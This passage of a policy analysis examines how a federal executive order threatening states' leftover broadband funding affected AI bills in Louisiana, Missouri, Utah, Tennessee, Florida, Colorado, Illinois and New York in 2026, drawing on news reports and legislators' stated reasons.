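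So the order did not stop legislators from filing bills, which takes little effort. But interest in AI was growing fast, and they might have filed or passed even more without it. The totals also don't show whether sponsors narrowed bills to avoid conflict with the order. The reasons legislators gave for dropping particular bills are better evidence of the order's effect.

### Louisiana and Missouri

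Louisiana legislators filed at least 23 AI bills for the session that began in March 2026, according to The Center Square (2026). By 1 April, six legislators from both parties had confirmed that they were shelving seven of the bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026).

In Louisiana, state Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions because "it could jeopardize some funding". Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills, one requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and the other protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices and likenesses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Cox said he liked his bills but that "rural Louisiana needs that broadband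 money".

State officials had encouraged this view. Josh Fleig, chief innovation officer of the state's economic development agency, told The Center Square that the order directed states "not to pass a bunch of restrictive AI laws" or risk losing their non-deployment funds. The article gives the state's total allocation as about $800 million, but the total was about $1.36 billion, so the $800 million is presumably the non-deployment portion.

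They faced pressures besides money. Cox and a few other legislators said that Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to withdraw their bills, and his spokeswoman declined to confirm or deny it. Senate President Cameron Henry had spoken to the White House twice and had also heard worries that the bills would limit technology already used in health care. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry, opposed AI regulation because it thought regulation would slow progress and help China.

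The broadband money probably did change some decisions in Louisiana. A Republican who did not want to fight Governor Landry could have used it as an excuse, but that explanation fits Luneau less well, because a Democrat has less reason to please Landry or Trump.

Five legislators told Louisiana Illuminator that they were still pursuing at least six AI bills despite the order, including a ban on AI-generated content in paid political advertisements and a ban on using surveillance data to charge customers different prices. Nothing in the order makes those bills safer than Luneau's. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, signed a bill restricting the fully automated processing of health claims, a subject close to that of Luneau's bill.

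Louisiana legislators had to guess which state AI laws Commerce would consider "onerous," because the department had not published its list. In February, NTIA chief of staff Brooke Donilon said the agency was trying to narrow the definition, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under a narrow definition, most of the bills that Louisiana gave up might not have counted as onerous.

Missouri senators raised the possible loss of federal broadband money without any reported prompting from Washington. A bill from Joe Nicola, a Republican, would always hold a person or organization liable for harm caused by an AI system, with the courts deciding who, and would deny AI systems legal personhood. When the Senate debated the bill in March, Jamie Burger, a Republican from a rural district, read the whole executive order aloud and asked Nicola to respond. He answered that "an executive order is not law",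 according to Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026).

Jason Bean, another rural Republican, thought the bill was not worth risking about $900 million in broadband money. In the House, Louis Riggs said of AI restrictions, "It will literally cost us $900 million." Riggs also criticized the administration's broadband policy, calling the federal "savings" theft and sponsoring a resolution to keep the money in Missouri.

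Nicola told the Missouri Independent that the money was the main source of opposition, but his opponents had other reasons. Bean worried about innovation, and Burger doubted that a state could control a technology that crosses its borders. Senator Mary Elizabeth Coleman objected to regulation for its own sake, although she supported an amendment requiring age checks for chatbots.

After the debate, Nicola called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, who told him that the bill was too broad and some penalties were "a bit steep", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. By 10 April, Nicola was on his eleventh version of the bill and willing to soften it for developers. Mitchell reports that almost $90 million was at risk, but that must be an error, since Missouri had $1.7 billion and an approved construction plan of $814 million.

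Missouri and Louisiana stood to lose a lot for their size, about $145 and $170 per resident in leftover broadband money, compared with about $12 in California. This fits the expectation that the threat would work best where broadband money matters most. But Republicans govern both states, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from loyalty to Trump.

New Mexico, which Democrats govern, has about $140 per resident in federal funding at stake. Its broadband director, Jeff Lopez, told legislators in June that his office had reviewed the state's laws and found none that could conflict with the order. *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding* (Davis, 2026) reports that the office advised on AI bills during the 2026 session and could do so again. Representative Tara Lujan, a Democrat, welcomed more advice but did not think the state should have to hold back on AI legislation.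 Davis mentions no New Mexico bill that failed because of the threat to funding, but the threat gave an office that finances internet networks a say in AI legislation.

### Utah and Tennessee

Utah's HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), resembled California's frontier AI law. Republican Doug Fiefia sponsored the bill, which called for developers of certain models to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It also protected employees who report dangers. A House committee supported the bill unanimously.

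Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward, and that one told him no change would satisfy them. On 12 February the White House sent the state's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo contains no legal argument and does not mention broadband money.

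Days later the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside. It never had a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security, and promised to keep studying the idea. State Republican leaders thought rules on developing AI could drive companies out of the country, according to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

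The White House was probably the main reason the bill failed. Melissa McKay, who supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). She was not neutral, but the timing supports her account. The committee had approved the bill without dissent, and the House stopped work on it within days of the memo.

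Other obstacles may have played a part. Fiefia's second bill, on companion chatbots, passed the House and went to the Senate. The White House's reported objections concerned only HB 286, yet Bloomberg Government reported that legislators ended the session on 6 March without passing any of the several bills to regulate AI that they had debated.

Tennessee's SB 2171 survived in a weaker form. On 24 March Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, asked a committee to support the bill, which covered frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later he backed an amendment that removed the frontier model rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Yager told the Senate on 7 April that the White House had called that morning and suggested the amendment, Mitchell reported.

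The administration seems to have objected mainly to laws like California's SB 53. MultiState adds Nebraska to the states where such bills stalled or changed. It concluded that chatbot bills were a safer choice for legislators because the order exempts child safety. That exemption does not cover the Commerce Department's list, but legislators could reasonably pay more attention to which bills the White House opposed than to the order's wording.

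Direct pressure is easier for the administration to use than the funding condition. It can telephone a state politician without drawing up a list of state laws, giving notice or getting authority from Congress, and the state cannot challenge the call in court. But this pressure depends on the politician caring what the White House thinks, so it would be much less useful in Illinois.

The administration's interference in state bills may also have made a federal law harder to negotiate. An unnamed source who worked on the Tennessee bill told Mitchell that interfering in Missouri and Tennessee had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" because the administration needed the support of Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

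### Florida's governor and House speaker

In Florida, both sides of the dispute were Republican. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights", SB 482, which would have required a parent's consent before a minor could hold an account with a companion chatbot. The bill would also have required chatbots to remind users that they were not human, and it would have let parents keep their children from using AI tools at school. The Senate approved it on 4 March with two votes against (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*).

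Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring Senate Bill 482 to a vote. He said the House and the White House were "on the same page" in wanting the federal government to deal with AI. The bill died on 13 March, according to LegiScan's *FL S0482* (2026).

DeSantis tried again in a special session. On 28 April the Senate passed a refiled version 37 to 1, according to *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026). Perez had already told the House it would vote only on new congressional maps. Explaining his decision to reporters, he said it was important to defer to the federal government and cited Trump's order, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026).

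The Daily Signal reported that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about the bill in February. But Perez was already skeptical of state AI laws, and he and DeSantis had feuded since Perez became speaker. At the special session, he also refused to take up the governor's unrelated bill to loosen school vaccine requirements. This suggests that SB 482 would have struggled in the House regardless of what the White House wanted.

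Industry also opposed the bill. AIF, a Florida business lobby, recorded its opposition in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). DeSantis blamed a "Big Tech cartel" for the bill's failure. Caputo's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) reports that one of the largest political groups supporting the AI industry gave $5 million in March to Byron Donalds, the favorite to succeed DeSantis. But Donalds sits in Congress and had no vote on the bill, so the donation is weak evidence of why it failed.

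The state's own cost was small. The legal department that would have enforced the law asked for $987,062 to hire four lawyers and two investigators, according to The Capitolist. Perez did not mention broadband money in his reported remarks. He used the order to argue about who should regulate AI, and he could have made that argument even if the order had no section 5.

### Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's 2024 law on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on it. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it "removes many important safety and testing requirements", a statement Broadband Breakfast quotes in part.

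Colorado's law was the only state law the order named, but the state had begun to retreat from it before the order was issued, so the retreat is a less clear success for the order than it first appears. Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed the law in 2024, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. Legislators therefore had to change the law in the spring session or let it take effect.

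The lawsuit added to the pressure, but it cannot have started the rewrite. When the parties asked for a pause in April, they already expected that the legislature might change the law. The pause made the change somewhat less urgent, but the legislature replaced the law anyway.

Other states retreated in a similar way. ABC News reported that governors had vetoed or otherwise blocked several broad AI bills they considered too hard on the industry, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. Legislators returned with narrower bills. Colorado's replacement fits that pattern, and opposition from a state's own governor is a simpler explanation for it than a federal threat.

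Some Colorado legislators may have considered broadband money, since the state had perhaps $410 million at risk, but none of the accounts cited here gives it as a reason for the new law. The new law also might not protect that money, because the FTC objects to parts of it too, and Colorado could still end up on the Commerce list.

Tyler Thompson, a technology lawyer in Denver, expects that the legal battle and the FTC's proposal will shift state legislation toward narrower subjects such as deepfakes, companion chatbots, children's safety and data centers, where the parties agree more often, according to Sequeira. Legislators in Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana had already found those subjects easier to legislate on.

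### Illinois and New York

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Its audit requirement took Illinois further than any other state, despite Trump's warning against state regulation. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press "we're pretty independent" when asked about the threat, according to ABC News.

Illinois had unusual reason to be careful because, at the end of June, NTIA had approved the final BEAD plan of every state except Illinois and California, Roll Call reported. The order threatens only the money left after those plans, but legislators might have feared losing the construction money too. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, asked Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, whether someone had told her to slow California's application, and Roth denied it. NTIA had approved both plans by September,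 so Illinois did not lose its main award over SB 315.

The threat was weak in Illinois partly because Democrats there had little to fear from voters for defying Trump. Many Republicans also supported SB 315, so opponents could not easily present it as a partisan provocation. The state's biometric privacy law might put Illinois on the Commerce list even without SB 315, and if legislators expected that, passing the bill added little risk.

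New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before the order, so the order could influence only what Governor Kathy Hochul did with the bill. She could have cited the order as a reason for a veto, but she signed the bill in December, as PYMNTS notes, about a week after Trump signed the order.

Hochul insisted on changes that brought the act closer to California's law, as technology companies had wanted. Industry lobbying and her caution shaped the negotiations more than broadband money did, since most of the bargaining came before the order. Two House Republicans later asked the Commerce Department to list the act, arguing that it made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. However, the changes had reduced the differences between state laws, which the order describes as a problem.

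In 2026 California also enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas of people, Jones reported. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried state officials and that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

### Republicans for and against the order

The White House's intervention in Utah provoked a protest from Republican legislators. On 3 March, more than 50 of them from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge; State Republicans Push Back* (2026). They wrote that state efforts were consistent with conservative principles and Trump's own goals, and cited the order's exemptions.

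Some of these lawmakers still took the White House's views into account. Thad Claggett, an Ohio representative who signed the letter, was overhauling his bill to deny AI legal personhood. He told Axios he would ask the White House for its views, but only once the bill was ready. Nicola said he took offense at a president telling states what to do, but then rewrote his bill to meet the president's objections.

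Among Republican governors, DeSantis opposed the administration most openly. Utah's Spencer Cox had argued before the order that states must protect children from AI, but he did not save HB 286. Landry sided with the administration, according to legislators whom his office asked to drop their bills. Attorneys general of both parties objected mostly in filings, where they told the FCC to leave state AI laws to Congress.

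Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who sponsored Texas's 2025 AI law, told Bloomberg Government that the law was "well within the intent" of the White House's framework because it bans specific harmful uses instead of guarding against what AI might theoretically do. Nicola argued against the broadband threat by pointing out that Texas had passed an AI law without losing money. That was true but not very reassuring in April, because NTIA had not yet paid non-deployment money to any state.

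Supporters of the order praised legislators who held back from regulating AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) commended Perez for stopping a "broad and vague" bill and protecting innovation. Erin Bendily of the Pelican Institute told The Center Square that contradictory state laws would raise costs and lead to litigation. Neither argument depends on broadband funding, and some opponents of state regulation would have opposed these bills even without the order, which mainly gave them a new argument to use with rural legislators.

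### How proposals in Congress affected the states

States also had to guess what Congress might do. On 20 March the White House asked Congress to override most state AI laws but leave states room to protect children. By 1 April, three AI bills had reached a floor vote in Louisiana. All three dealt with sexual content involving minors, and each passed unanimously. The Louisiana Illuminator suggested that the White House's position could explain this. It may have helped, but two of the bills had passed the Senate in March, and such bills are popular regardless.

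States would have less reason to pass AI laws if a federal law overrode them. In early June, a draft House bill proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Leading members of both parties quickly criticized it. Already in April, lawmakers had faced "long odds" of passing a federal standard in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). Pritzker signed the Illinois law a few weeks after the June draft, which suggests that he did not expect Congress to override it soon or thought it worth having in the meantime.

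The FRONTIER Act would limit new state duties for developers but spare laws that protect minors and rules for businesses and people who use AI, Broadband Breakfast reported. That would give states more reason to regulate chatbots for children and the use of AI in hiring. If Congress instead adopted the "floor" that Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November, it would reward the stricter state laws that the order discourages.

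In January 2026, Senate Democrats proposed to block funding for carrying out the order and filed the measure as an amendment to a spending package (Casper 2026, *New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump's AI Executive Order*). House Democrats, including Doris Matsui, sponsored a bill to repeal the order. Neither proposal gave states much protection in the 2026 sessions, because Republicans controlled both houses and Trump could veto either measure.

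States could also lose the money for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2025 Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, proposed returning the $21 billion to the Treasury, according to the Missouri Independent. A legislator who expected the money to be returned had no financial reason to drop an AI bill.

### What commentators expected

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that Republican legislators would keep proposing AI bills, but that the threat might intimidate the governors and speakers who control the "choke point". His prediction fits Utah and Louisiana well. It fits Florida less well, because Perez had his own reasons, and Missouri hardly at all, because two rank-and-file senators stalled Nicola's bill.

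Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, made a related point about the FTC's proposed statement in July. According to Sequeira, he said the real effect of the statement and the order's Task Force was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". On this view, the administration can change a bill without winning in court or even withholding money.

Other observers thought the broadband threat was empty. When the draft order leaked in November 2025, Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations* pointed out that few people expected states to keep the non-deployment funds anyway. Legal critics also discounted the threat because they doubted that NTIA could lawfully withhold the money. By June, the order did not seem to have discouraged states from trying to regulate AI, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

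Carson and the Associated Press were both largely right, but about different things. The Associated Press was relying on the number of bills across the country, while Carson was describing what happens to bills after legislators introduce them. Those who called the threat empty assumed that legislators would discount it as a lawyer or a broadband expert would, but some in Missouri and Louisiana did not. Bean could take the threat seriously without believing that NTIA would win in court, as long as he thought that a small chance of losing $900 million outweighed the good that Nicola's bill would do.

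Most of the threat's reported effects were also on bills that the order's drafters probably did not have in mind, such as measures to give musicians control over copies of their voices and to require notices to job applicants. These differ greatly from the catastrophic-risk rules and discrimination duties that the administration attacked. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois remained in place.

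A third group wanted one national rule but thought only Congress should make it. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard but still had to protect his constituents. Nicola and Burger, on opposite sides in Missouri, both preferred federal legislation. They disagreed over what a state should do while Congress fails to act. Burger thought a state law could not achieve much because people would cross into Illinois or Arkansas, while Nicola thought waiting left people unprotected.

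Technology companies also want a national rule, and CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, called a consistent national approach "essential". Her group and the law firm WilmerHale both expect more state legislation in 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts a "dramatic uptick" after Democrats won both houses of Congress and most of the governorships at stake in November. Fiefia expects to return to the subject in Utah in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill.
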